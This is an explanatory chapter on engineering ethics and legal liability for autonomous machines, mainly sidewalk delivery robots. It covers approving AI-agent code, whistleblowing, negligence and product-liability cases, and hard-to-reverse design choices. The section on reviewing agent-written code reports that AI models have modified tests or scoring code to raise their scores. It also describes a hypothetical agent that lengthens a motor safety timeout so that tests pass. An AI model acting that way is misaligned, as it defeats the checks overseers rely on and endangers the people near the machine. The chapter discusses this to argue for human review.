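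Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI, including a development lead at a large vehicle company. All six called ethics useful but said that their AI development practices did not take it into account. They worried about harm, and most had taken practical steps to address it, such as building backup systems or removing unpredictable features. But they passed the main responsibility to users, who were supposed to judge the system's suggestions for themselves. They also thought that users had little need to know how the system worked, which makes its suggestions hard to judge.

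Six interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is, and only one interviewee worked on vehicles. The attitude would be a poor guide for engineers of delivery robots, because a pedestrian in the robot's path is not a user, has not read any instructions and is not given a suggestion to consider.

Vakkuri and colleagues also concluded that regulation makes developers more aware of ethical issues. Their interviewee in healthcare partly contradicted this, saying the rules were so clear that the team thought less about ethics. Thinking less about ethics may be fine while the rules cover the danger, but it is a bad habit in a field such as sidewalk robots, where the rules are new and differ from city to city.

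### Approving code that nobody has read

Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* is a well-known guide to writing readable programs, announced in July 2026 that he did not read any of the code his AI agents wrote. He relied on tests, quality metrics and other constraints, and said he had very high confidence in the result. The programmer Mark Seemann discusses the announcement in *Releasing AI-generated software* (2026), an essay on who is responsible for such code, and notes that Martin has since changed his approach.

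Suppose an AI agent rewrites 4,000 lines of the software that turns a delivery robot's planned speeds into motor commands, and every test passes. An engineer has an hour before the release. Can she honestly say she has a well-founded belief that the new version is safe?

One can make a good case that an engineer may approve AI-written code without reading all of it. The 1999 Software Engineering Code of Ethics requires a well-founded belief that software is safe, along with adequate review, but does not require anyone to read every line. Engineers already run compiler-generated machine code that nobody has inspected. They also approve pedestrian detectors based on test results, because they would learn nothing from reading millions of learned parameters. It would be odd to reject such evidence for readable code when engineers already accept it for components that nobody can read.

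Reading code also catches fewer mistakes than people tend to assume. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) cites a study of 570 code-review comments at Microsoft, of which only 14% concerned defects. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which 385 developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Labelling the code as AI-written had no clear effect. Seemann argues that demanding perfection from agents would hold them to a standard that human programmers never met. He sees no inherent barrier to agents doing better than people, though he doesn't claim that they already do.

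These arguments work well for a shopping website. They are much weaker for code that moves a machine through a crowd.

Unlike an agent, which interprets a loosely worded request and may interpret it differently next time, a compiler follows a fixed procedure and has thousands of other users who help expose its faults. The comparison with the pedestrian detector is also flawed. Engineers can tolerate a detector they cannot read because they surround it with parts they can read, such as the microcontroller rule that stops the motors after 200 milliseconds without a valid command. If an agent rewrites those parts too and nobody reads them, the robot loses the safeguards that made the detector acceptable.

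Tests also cover only a sample of what can happen. Suppose the software has a probability *p* of causing a dangerous failure at each road crossing, and that crossings are independent. The chance of *n* crossings without a dangerous failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, engineers would therefore need about three million realistic crossings without a dangerous failure. A fleet that makes 125,000 crossings a day would take 24 days and, strictly speaking, would have to start again after every relevant change. Simulation is faster, but its results are reliable only to the extent that the simulated street behaves like a real one.

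Some faults are particularly hard to find by testing. Seemann mentions the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients fatal overdoses because of a race condition, an error that appears only when events happen in a particular order. Testers may run such a program thousands of times without hitting that order. Someone reading the code carefully might notice that two parts of the program can change the same value at once, though there is no guarantee.

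Finally, an AI agent may have changed the tests without the engineer knowing. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao et al., 2026) cites a 2025 report by the evaluation group METR that leading AI models had modified tests or scoring code to raise their own scores. A passed test is weaker evidence that the code works when the agent could also edit the test.

Cheong and colleagues reviewed 33 philosophy papers on AI agents, partly to ask whether approving a large agent-written change amounts to meaningful control. They are especially concerned about choices that look like implementation details. For example, while tidying the motor code, an agent might lengthen the 200-millisecond limit to 500 because the alarm kept interrupting a test. At 3 metres per second, the robot would travel 1.5 metres before cutting its motors, instead of 60 centimetres. The change might pass all the tests without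 anyone having decided that the extra 90 centimetres were acceptable.

They suggest that teams should:

- name the kinds of choice that an agent must refer to a human
- keep each agent-written change small enough for one person to review
- back up written instructions to the agent with automatic checks
- watch for changes to the tests
- record which agent and settings produced a change, and who approved it

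Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested these suggestions on software teams. They take little effort, though, and following the first would have caught the longer time limit.

How much an engineer needs to read should depend on what the code can do. Good tests may be enough for the app that shows customers where their delivery is. For the code between the planner and the motors, somebody competent should read the whole change. The alternative is to keep a small, separate safety program that limits speed and stops the robot, make sure that agents cannot alter it, and read that program in full. But such a program justifies approval only for the dangers it prevents. A speed limit will not stop a robot from rolling slowly off the kerb in front of a cyclist. Someone also has to read the tests, because the engineer's belief that the code is safe depends on them. By this standard,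 the engineer who has one hour to review 4,000 lines should not approve the release.

### What standards, reviewers and vendors ask for

The main safety standards for software predate coding agents. DO-178C, for aircraft, dates from 2011, and the current edition of ISO 26262, for road vehicles, dates from 2018. Both require more evidence as the possible harm increases, including reviews, links from code to requirements, and measurements of how much of the code the tests exercise. A manufacturer must show that a tool is reliable enough before using its output without fully checking it. This is hard to show for an agent that may answer the same request in different ways. Software can automatically check many of the rules in MISRA C, a set of rules for writing safer C programs, but code that follows them all can still stop a sidewalk robot too late. None of these standards was written for sidewalk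 robots, so the robots' makers have to decide how far to follow them.

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), an analysis of 978 posts by developers, includes a complaint from one reviewer who felt like the first human ever to see the AI-written code. It also describes rules that some developers have set for such code. Some reviewers refused changes of more than 500 lines, some made the author review the agent's code first, and some brought in a second team.

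Reviewing code is also only part of supervising an agent, because an agent can delete files or expose passwords while it works without leaving any trace in the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others. They may have used agents more freely, but the result gives little support to the idea that knowing about incidents makes developers careful.

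Companies that sell coding agents generally leave customers to check the code. Farrag and Saber compared the instructions for four agents with 18 policy documents from seven providers. The terms of one product, Cursor, make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, yet its instructions describe a feature that evaluates a change and records its own approval. Two of the agents require a person to act before code joins the main version. A third can approve changes below a risk threshold that a human has set, and the fourth comes only with advice. Farrag and Saber found no record in these documents that would show whether a user had carried out the required check. The contracts bind only the vendor and the customer, so they do not determine what anyone owes an injured pedestrian.

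The engineer who clicks "approve" may therefore become the moral crumple zone. Seemann imagines a judge telling a developer that the court cannot imprison a language model but can sentence the person who signed off the release. According to *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the research literature consistently treats accountability as the part of the job that stays with humans. This is reasonable as long as the engineer has the time to review the code and the authority to reject it. Under the 1999 code, managers must not ask engineers to do anything that breaks it. A manager who sets a pace too fast for anyone to review safety-critical changes breaks this rule, even without telling anyone to skip a review.

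Better records would help to divide responsibility fairly. If the engineer notes which parts of the code she read, which tests she relied on and what she did not check, an investigator can later tell whether she was careless or had been given an impossible task, which a record of her approval alone would not show.

### Refusing and speaking up

An engineer who lacks a well-founded belief that the software is safe should withhold her approval. Under the 1999 code, she should also document the problem, collect evidence and report it promptly to her employer or client. Refusing to sign does not stop the release, because a manager can ask a colleague who knows less about the problem to sign instead. So she should make sure whoever decides next has seen her evidence.

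An engineer whose manager does nothing about a safety concern can take it to the safety team or senior executives. After that, the professional codes allow her to go outside the company. ACM warns that careless reports can do harm, and asks engineers to assess the situation carefully first. Its code permits them to disclose confidential information that is evidence of a breach of the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself, but only to appropriate authorities, normally a regulator rather than a newspaper. This leaves a gap, since a new kind of robot may be dangerous without breaking any specific law, and there may be no single regulator in charge of it.

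According to McNamara and colleagues, engineers at Volkswagen objected to management about the software that cheated emissions tests, but did not take their concerns to the authorities. The software followed written rules and involved no machine learning. By 2017 the scandal had cost Volkswagen about $30 billion, and one study estimated that the extra pollution would cause 59 early deaths in the United States alone. That year a US court sentenced James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, to 40 months in prison.

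The 1999 code was fairly clear about what engineers in that position should do. They knew of a danger to the public, and their managers had heard the objection and carried on. An outside report would also have had a good chance of working, because the software was deceiving the regulators themselves. Saying this afterwards is much easier than risking a career on it, particularly when the harm is spread so thinly that no engineer will ever meet a victim.

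Some engineers who report safety problems have legal protection against retaliation. A 2019 EU directive forbids retaliation against workers who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, including product safety and transport safety. It also requires companies with at least 50 workers to set up internal reporting channels. In the United States, federal law bars vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealers from punishing employees for reporting safety defects, and a separate program can pay whistleblowers a share of large penalties.

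This protection is incomplete. A sidewalk robot is probably not a motor vehicle under the US law, so an engineer who builds one may have to rely on state rules, which vary. The EU directive protects reports of *breaches*, so its protection is less certain for someone who reports a lawful but dangerous design. Legal protection also often comes only after the employer has dismissed the engineer and she has found the money and patience to bring a claim.

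The professional codes give engineers little protection when they raise concerns. The 1999 code forbids managers to punish anyone for raising ethical concerns, and ACM treats retaliation against people who report violations in good faith as a breach of its own code, but ACM can discipline only managers who are members. Employers can help more by giving someone outside the product team the power to hold a release, and by letting engineers reach that person without going through the manager whose deadline is at stake.

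## The legal duty of care

An engineer who carelessly breaches a professional code can lose her membership of a professional society. If the same carelessness injures someone, that person can sue, usually for negligence, which is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances.

Suppose a delivery robot drives into a man in a dark coat at dusk because its pedestrian detector missed him. In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, he would have to prove four things:

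1. Duty: the manufacturer owed him a duty of care.
2. Breach: its conduct fell below the standard of care, the level of care against which a court judges it.
3. Causation: he would probably have escaped injury if the manufacturer had been careful, and the injury was a foreseeable kind of result.
4. Damage: he suffered harm for which the law gives compensation.

When a machine injures someone, duty and damage are usually easy to prove. Courts have long held that the maker of a machine owes care to the people the machine could foreseeably injure, and an injury such as a broken ankle will show on an X-ray.

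Breach is harder to prove. A missed pedestrian does not prove carelessness, because even the best detector sometimes misses people. The man has to show that a careful company would have done something differently. Perhaps the team collected hardly any images of people at dusk, never measured the error rate at dusk, or measured it and launched anyway. The evidence for any of this is in the company's own files.

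Causation is usually the hardest element to prove when the fault lies in a learned component. Suppose the files show that only 1% of the training images were taken at dusk. The man still has to show that a detector trained on more of them would probably have detected him, and nobody can determine that by inspecting the model. His expert could add dusk images, retrain the detector several times and run each new version on the robot's recording of the accident. The versions will differ because training starts from random numbers. If seven out of ten detect the man in time, he has decent evidence, because in a civil case he only has to prove that causation is more likely than not. But the experiment requires the company's data, software and recording, and it could easily cost more than the damages he would recover for his ankle.

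Lawyers have good reason to challenge the design around a learned component rather than its training, because the effect of a missing safeguard is much easier to demonstrate. An expert can fit an emergency brake to the same model of robot, drive the robot at a dummy and see whether it stops.

### Weighing a precaution against its cost

No court expects a manufacturer to take every conceivable precaution. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away, the American judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula. A careful person takes a precaution if

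B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only makes the harm less likely, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability. Jurors rarely see the formula itself, but courts weigh much the same things in words.

Suppose the delivery robot relies on cameras, and its maker is considering adding an ultrasonic sensor that stops the robot when something is very close. The figures here are invented. The sensor costs $600 over a robot's working life. Without it, one robot in 800 will seriously injure somebody during that life. The sensor would prevent 80% of those injuries, which lowers the probability of a serious injury by one in 1,000. If the average loss per injury is $1 million, the sensor avoids an expected loss of $1,000 per robot. This is more than the sensor costs, so a careful company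 would fit it.

The calculation should also include the sensor's faults. If it sometimes stops the robot mid-crossing for a blowing leaf, and those stops cause $500 of expected harm per robot, the net benefit falls to $500 and the company may leave the sensor out. The 80% figure is also an assumption about how the sensor performs when the cameras fail. If the cameras and the second sensor each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their failures are independent, the pair will miss one in a million. But if heavy rain impairs both, so that the second sensor fails in half the cases where the cameras fail, the pair will miss one in 2,000.

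Nobody knows these probabilities. If the true injury rate were one robot in 2,000 instead of one in 800, the benefit would fall to $400 and the answer would change. Even a clean record would not establish the rate. If it were one in 800, a company that ran 2,000 robots to the end of their lives would still have about an 8% chance of seeing no serious injuries. The formula is more useful for identifying which estimate the engineers' decision depends on than for making the decision.

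Others object to putting a price on life. In 1973 Ford sent the US vehicle safety regulator an estimate that preventing fuel leaks in rollover crashes would cost $137 million, at $11 a vehicle, and save $49.5 million. It counted each of 180 deaths as a loss of about $200,000. For 2023 the US Department of Transportation valued a death at $13.2 million, which would make Ford's 180 deaths worth nearly $2.4 billion. The repairs would cost about $1 billion after inflation, so the same calculation would now favor making them. Defenders of the formula can fairly reply that a company which leaves out a sensor has implicitly put a price on injuries. That does not answer the complaint that the company keeps the $600 while a pedestrian bears a risk they never agreed to.

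A company that copies its competitors' precautions instead of weighing the costs and risks itself may still be negligent. Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand gave the classic reason, which is that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. The tugs in that case had no working radios, so they missed a storm warning and lost their barges, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

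Industry custom was also at issue when a driver sued Toyota because his 2005 pickup had no electronic stability control. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that the lower court had let Toyota show that the industry did not customarily fit it. In 2018 the California Supreme Court agreed that jurors may hear such evidence when it helps them judge the design, but it did not let custom decide the case.

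Treating industry custom as a full defence would also give manufacturers a reason not to adopt safer designs. In a 2025 letter to that court, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research organisation, cited SawStop, a device that stops a table saw's blade when it touches skin. Its inventor alleged that the leading saw makers avoided it for fear that fitting it to some saws would count against them in lawsuits over saws without it. Because no manufacturer adopted the device, it did not become industry standard, which in turn kept manufacturers from adopting it.

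### Ortiz and the optional brake

In June 2020, a truck driver in California drove into the back of Lupe Ortiz's car at a red light at over 55 mph (89 km/h), killing her and her passenger. Daimler had built the truck in August 2018 without Detroit Assurance 4.0, a system that warns the driver of stopped traffic and brakes if the driver does nothing. In March 2018, the company had announced that the system would become standard on new trucks of this model, but customers could still decline it, and a dealership had ordered this truck without it.

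Ortiz's children sued Daimler for negligent design and strict liability, which is liability for harm from a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. The trial judge ended both claims before they reached a jury, because an attentive driver could have stopped in time.

The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in June 2025 in *Ortiz v. Daimler Truck North America LLC* (FindLaw). It held that an injury can have more than one legal cause. Inattentive truck drivers are foreseeable, and Daimler had designed the system for that situation. The court also refused to exempt collision avoidance systems from the general duty of care, because an exemption would leave manufacturers with no duty to install them even if they were "undeniably inexpensive, feasible, and effective".

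The ruling does not require Daimler to fit the system to every truck. The law firm Bowman and Brooke's *California Court of Appeal Rules Against Manufacturer on ADAS Claim* (2025) stresses that duty and breach are separate questions, so a jury could still decide that Daimler took reasonable care when it left the system out. The court did not examine how well the system worked at different speeds and in different conditions.

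The evidence on cost does not help Daimler much, though. The system had a list price of $4,324, and one witness put the actual charge at a little over $2,000. If a death counts as a loss of $13.2 million, spending $2,000 per truck is worthwhile if it prevents at least one death per 6,600 trucks over their working lives, ignoring any harm from false braking. Under the strict liability claim, uncertainty about how many deaths the system would prevent would hurt Daimler, because once the children show that the design caused the death, California's risk-benefit test requires Daimler to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its dangers.

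ICLE objects that such rulings let juries second-guess engineers with hindsight. It notes that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, was still studying these systems, and that in 2023 the agency investigated 18 complaints that Daimler's Freightliner trucks had braked when there was no obstacle. ICLE also argues that Daimler developed and promoted the system, then was sued for respecting its customers' choice. The false braking is a good reason to choose carefully *which* system to fit. The argument from customer choice is weaker, because Ortiz, who died, was not the customer who made that choice and saved the money.

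Other courts have been more sympathetic to manufacturers. Franklin & Prokopik's *New Theories of Liability Against Vehicle Manufacturers Based on Advanced Safety Features* (2026) contrasts *Ortiz* with *Berkoski v. Honda*, in which a New Jersey appeals court found that a 2016 Honda without lane-keeping aids was reasonably safe. The judges also saw little evidence that the aids would have activated or prevented the crash.

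Daimler asked the California Supreme Court to review the Ortiz ruling, and the status of that request is unclear. Ortiz is not on the list of pending civil cases that the California Supreme Court (2026) issued in July, but the list may leave out cases that the court is holding until it decides a related one. ICLE had asked the court to hold Ortiz until it decided a case about the drug company Gilead.

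In Gilead, decided on 3 August 2026, the court held that drug makers owe users of a non-defective drug no duty of care over whether and when to sell a safer alternative, as Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Holds That Drug Manufacturers Cannot Be Held Liable* (2026) explains. Gibson Dunn represented industry groups on the winning side and expects similar claims to struggle. But the users who sued Gilead accepted that their drug was not defective, whereas Ortiz's children say the truck was. Gilead's alternative also needed years of testing, while Daimler was already selling its system. The decision therefore threatens the children's negligence claim more than their claim that the truck was defective.

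Designers should treat making a brake or sensor optional as a safety decision. A team that leaves one off the cheaper model should write down why that model is still reasonably safe for the people around it, and the fact that the customer did not order the part is a poor reason.

### Benavides and the limits of Autopilot

The other major case concerns a safeguard that would have limited where drivers could use Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed but needs an attentive driver. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside the parked car, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

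Their lawyers argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system was not designed for, although the company could have used the car's location to prevent this. They also argued that Tesla did too little to check that drivers were paying attention. In his closing argument, their lead lawyer said that the name "Autopilot" misled people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

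In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% to blame for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported.

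Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the verdict creates a duty to adopt safety features that are not industry standard. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) challenges only the punitive damages, arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury mainly blamed the driver. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages.

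The Benavides verdict makes it risky for manufacturers to state an operational design domain in the manual but let the machine run outside it. If a sidewalk robot is designed only for streets with kerbs and can determine its location, a jury may well ask why its makers let it drive on a street without kerbs. However, a single verdict does not set a binding precedent, and Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023.

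### Why claims reach the manufacturer

In both cases the design claim was against the company, not its engineers. An employed engineer can in principle be personally liable for her careless work, but claimants seldom sue her, because her employer is vicariously liable for it and has far more money and insurance.

Suing the company also spares claimants the problem of many hands, because they don't have to find out which of forty engineers chose the training images. Strict liability applies to the businesses that make or sell the product, so a salaried engineer is not normally a defendant. Even if she is sued and loses, her employer often has to cover the loss. California, for example, generally requires employers to reimburse staff for losses they incur by doing their jobs. A freelance engineer who sells a navigation module under her own name has no such protection, because she may count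 as its manufacturer.

This arrangement is reasonable, since the company decides the budget, the deadline and the launch. But as a result, a damages award may put little direct pressure on the person who trained the detector. Some lawyers have therefore asked whether software engineers should answer for their work as doctors do.

### The debate on malpractice

US courts have generally refused to hold programmers to the standard of care used in malpractice cases. Under that standard, a court judges a surgeon mainly by what competent surgeons do, not by what jurors think is reasonable, so a surgeon who followed an accepted method will usually meet it even if the patient died. In 1979 a federal court in New Jersey rejected "computer malpractice" because technical complexity alone did not justify greater liability. Other courts have pointed out that programmers need no licence and share no required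 training.

Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues in *Software as a Profession* (2020) that the courts have this backwards. In his view, malpractice law is for essential work that can go badly even when the practitioner is skilled, so a court can infer little from a bad result about whether the practitioner was careful. Complex software fits because nobody can rid it of all errors and experts disagree about the best methods. Choi treats the field's immaturity, which ACM cited against licensing, as a reason to judge programmers by a professional standard.

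His proposal would protect engineers as well as expose them to liability. The engineer who trained the robot's detector could defend herself by showing that a respectable group of her peers tests detectors for dusk conditions in the same way, but she would have no defence if no competent engineer worked as she did.

The main objection is that the profession would then set its own standard, and its habits may be poor. For example, if most developers approve their coding agents' actions without looking closely, a standard based on custom would excuse them. Hand refused to excuse the tug owners on that ground. Professionals also owe their duties mainly to clients and patients, rather than to third parties such as pedestrians.

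In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), Chinmayi Sharma, another law professor, went further than Choi by proposing to license AI engineers and make them liable for malpractice. Choi has been more hesitant about AI than about conventional software, partly because society did not yet depend on AI work in the same way, but that reason has weakened quickly. For machines that move among strangers, however, ordinary negligence still seems the better standard, because courts can hear expert evidence about good engineering practice without letting it decide the case.

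### When programmers might be criminally liable

An engineer convicted of a crime must serve any prison sentence herself, although her company can pay damages on her behalf. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a book chapter on self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, examines when a programmer could be guilty of a crime such as manslaughter or negligent homicide. Prosecutors would have to prove that her conduct caused the death and that she had the required state of mind, such as criminal negligence. The chapter focuses on causation.

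It proposes that a programmer has enough control over an outcome if she could understand and foresee the risk, and if dealing with it was among her "functional obligations", roughly her job duties. The results for self-driving cars are as follows.

| Source of the crash | Does the programmer have enough control? |
|---|---|
| A badly designed algorithm for recognising objects or predicting movement | Possibly |
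| Wrong labels in the training data | Arguably not |
| Behaviour learned from real driving data | Only if she could foresee the specific risk |
| A dashboard that fails to alert the driver | Arguably not, since the dashboard is not her job |
| False data from other cars | Probably not |
| Hacking | Depends on whether she could foresee the attack and should have guarded against it |
| A pedestrian who unforeseeably slips into the road | No |

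Some of these answers are too lenient on programmers. The chapter assumes that programmers do not yet know enough about the reliability of training data to owe a duty to check it. Yet engineers know that labels contain errors, and they can easily check a sample. A programmer who skips that check can foresee the kind of failure that follows.

Relying on job duties creates a different problem. A "full-stack" engineer may well be responsible for the dashboard, and a company could divide the work so finely that no one's duties include the danger. In the chapter, "programmer" is an acknowledged simplification for a large group of people. The chapter also omits the rules on assisting another person's crime, which might apply to some of them.

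For now, the risk of prosecution is largely theoretical for engineers who make honest mistakes. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged only the safety driver. A programmer who hides a known danger from the people deciding whether to launch would be in a much worse legal position than one who reports it.

### Judging the machine as a driver

A victim who cannot prove what went wrong inside a learned model might still be able to prove that the car drove badly. *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) therefore proposes that legislatures create a legal category of "computer driver" and make manufacturers legally responsible for its negligent driving.

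Suppose a robotaxi runs a red light and hits a cyclist. Under the proposal, the manufacturer would have to pay if the cyclist showed that a careful human driver would have stopped and that the car's failure to stop caused the injury. Nobody would need to retrain a detector or read the source code. If the cyclist had no lights, the court could reduce her compensation for her share of the fault, as it would with a human driver. The proposal also preserves the American division of powers, in which the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers.

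In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that it is not enough for manufacturers to show that their cars are safer than human drivers on average. They imagine automated cars that cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, but cause every remaining death by rolling through a stop sign. Most people would not accept that, and a human driver who ran a stop sign could not escape liability by pointing to thirty years of safe driving.

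It is also hard to measure whether a computer driver is safer than the average human driver. Koopman and Widen give a US rate of about one death per 74 million miles. By the same calculation as for the delivery robot's road crossings, a company would need about 222 million comparable miles without a death to show that its computer driver does better. A fair comparison also has to account for the average human driver having an older car and driving in snow.

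However, the careful human driver may be the wrong standard for a machine. A car with lidar can detect a pedestrian in the dark whom no human driver would notice, and it would be strange to excuse a collision because a human would have hit the pedestrian too. One answer is to treat careful human driving as a minimum and let victims bring ordinary design claims when a machine could have done better.

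Liability for each bad manoeuvre might also delay cars that would save lives overall. Koopman and Widen cite an influential 2017 argument by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves for deploying automated cars once they are just 10% safer than human drivers. But liability does not ban these cars, and if a fleet causes fewer negligent crashes than human drivers, its manufacturer should also pay less compensation per mile.

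*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) objects to technology-specific laws in general, arguing that they quickly go out of date and favour large companies, while general rules on harm adapt well enough. This is a fair warning against writing statutes around today's robotaxis. However, the general rules leave a gap for small injuries. A claim for a broken ankle rarely justifies the cost of experts who can prove a design defect, whereas a video showing that the car ran a red light is cheap.

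The proposal covers vehicles on public roads. Extending it to sidewalk robots would be difficult because no one has settled how a careful person would drive a knee-high vehicle through a crowd. The comparison with a human driver hardly applies to drones and care robots.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has made a broader change that covers robots and drones as well as cars. Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985. Neither version requires victims to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the manufacturer must compensate anyone injured by the defect. The new directive adapts these rules to software and makes defects easier to prove.

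*The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) explains that the EU's reformed product liability law defines software as a product, including AI systems and updates. The law exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, but a company that builds such software into its robot is liable for the software's defects. The law can also cover a digital service, such as a traffic data feed for a navigation system, if the product needs the service and the manufacturer controls it. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after sale, its likely interaction with other products, and its cybersecurity.

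The first possible defendants are the manufacturers of the product and of any defective component. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it back on the market or into use, counts as its manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative, and failing those, against companies further down the supply chain. Employed engineers are not among the possible defendants.

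A man hit by a robot would benefit most from the rules on evidence. If he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results or the recording of the accident. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court may also order the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, and raw sensor logs would probably not qualify. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

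The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) describes other ways the directive eases the burden of proof. A court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, which could include rules in the EU AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act. It also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use. When proof is excessively difficult, the court may find it enough that a defect, or its role in the injury, was *likely*. The man might therefore succeed without retraining the detector ten times. The company can still rebut these presumptions, and its best evidence will often be records its engineers made before the accident.

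Under the old rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it first sold the product. The new directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, updates or related services within the manufacturer's control, or from the manufacturer's failure to supply an update necessary for safety. Suppose electric scooters become common on sidewalks two years after the robot's launch, and its detector cannot recognise them reliably. If the manufacturer can still send updates but does not fix the problem, the robot may become defective even though the robot itself has not changed.

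A manufacturer is not liable for a missing update if the owner refused to install the one it supplied. In many countries it can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product, though the directive lets member states exclude that defence. Liability normally ends ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification, which may be a software update, can start a new period.

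As first published, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applied to products placed on the market *after* 9 December 2026, while the old rules covered only those placed on the market *before* that date. Neither covered a robot placed on the market on 9 December itself. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), published in May, closed this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026". Robots placed on the market before 9 December stay under the old rules, so for years a fleet may contain identical machines under different liability laws.

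A directive also has to become national law before victims can rely on it fully against a private company. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass these laws. In May, Michot and Kristensen described the legislation as still pending and expected it to differ between countries, for example on what evidence companies must disclose. In a country that misses the deadline, judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a robot company. A manufacturer with robots in several countries therefore has to check each country's law.

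## Design decisions that are hard to reverse

In the EU, a manufacturer can be liable for a robot's defects for ten years after putting it on the market, but before the first one leaves the factory, its engineers have already decided much of what the robot can do. If they mount the camera 30 centimetres above the ground, for example, every later version of the pedestrian detector has to work with images taken from that height.

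### Why some choices persist

Engineers can send new software to 2,000 robots overnight, but a technician has to open each robot to install a new camera. If customers own the robots, they also have to agree to the change and bring the robots in.

Other parts of the system also come to depend on an early choice. If the team moved the camera, every image would look different, so they would have to collect and label new images, retrain the detector, retune the components that use it and repeat the tests.

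If the robots did not record near misses during their first winter, no amount of money can recover that data later.

A design decision is harder to reverse when a contract or an outside approval depends on it. A lidar maker may offer a discount for a three-year order, and a city may permit robots only up to a certain weight. A safety assessor approves a particular combination of hardware and software. An engineer might fit a heavier battery in a week but then need a year to get a new permit for it.

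The age of a design decision has little to do with how hard it is to reverse. A ten-year-old cloud program that sorts orders may be easy to replace, while a camera the team chose last month is hard to replace if the factory has already built 500 robots around it. Engineers can judge the difficulty by asking what the company would have to do to undo the choice and who else would have to agree.

The same test separates these choices from ordinary technical debt. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the debt comparison in 1992 to describe code that a team ships before it is tidy. Like a loan, untidy code gets the product out sooner, and the team pays "interest" as extra work on every later change. The team can usually repay the debt by rewriting its own code, without anyone else's permission. But the debt can become harder to repay when others depend on the code. A confusing data format,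 for example, is a nuisance while one program reads it, but it is much harder to change once three customers have built their own software around it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Engineers could avoid many of these problems if they knew at the start which choices they would regret, but often they don't. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained that people can change a technology cheaply early in its life but cannot yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is visible, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

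Before production starts, engineers can move the delivery robot's camera by editing a drawing, but nobody has yet seen how the robot copes with electric scooters or how wheelchair users get past it on a narrow pavement. Two years later, the company has many complaints to learn from, but correcting the camera's position now means modifying 2,000 robots.

Collingridge's own answer was to stop relying on forecasts. He advised decision-makers to expect mistakes, look for them actively, and prefer options they could correct quickly and cheaply. In engineering, this favours flexible designs, such as a computer that plugs into a standard connector instead of one soldered to the main board.

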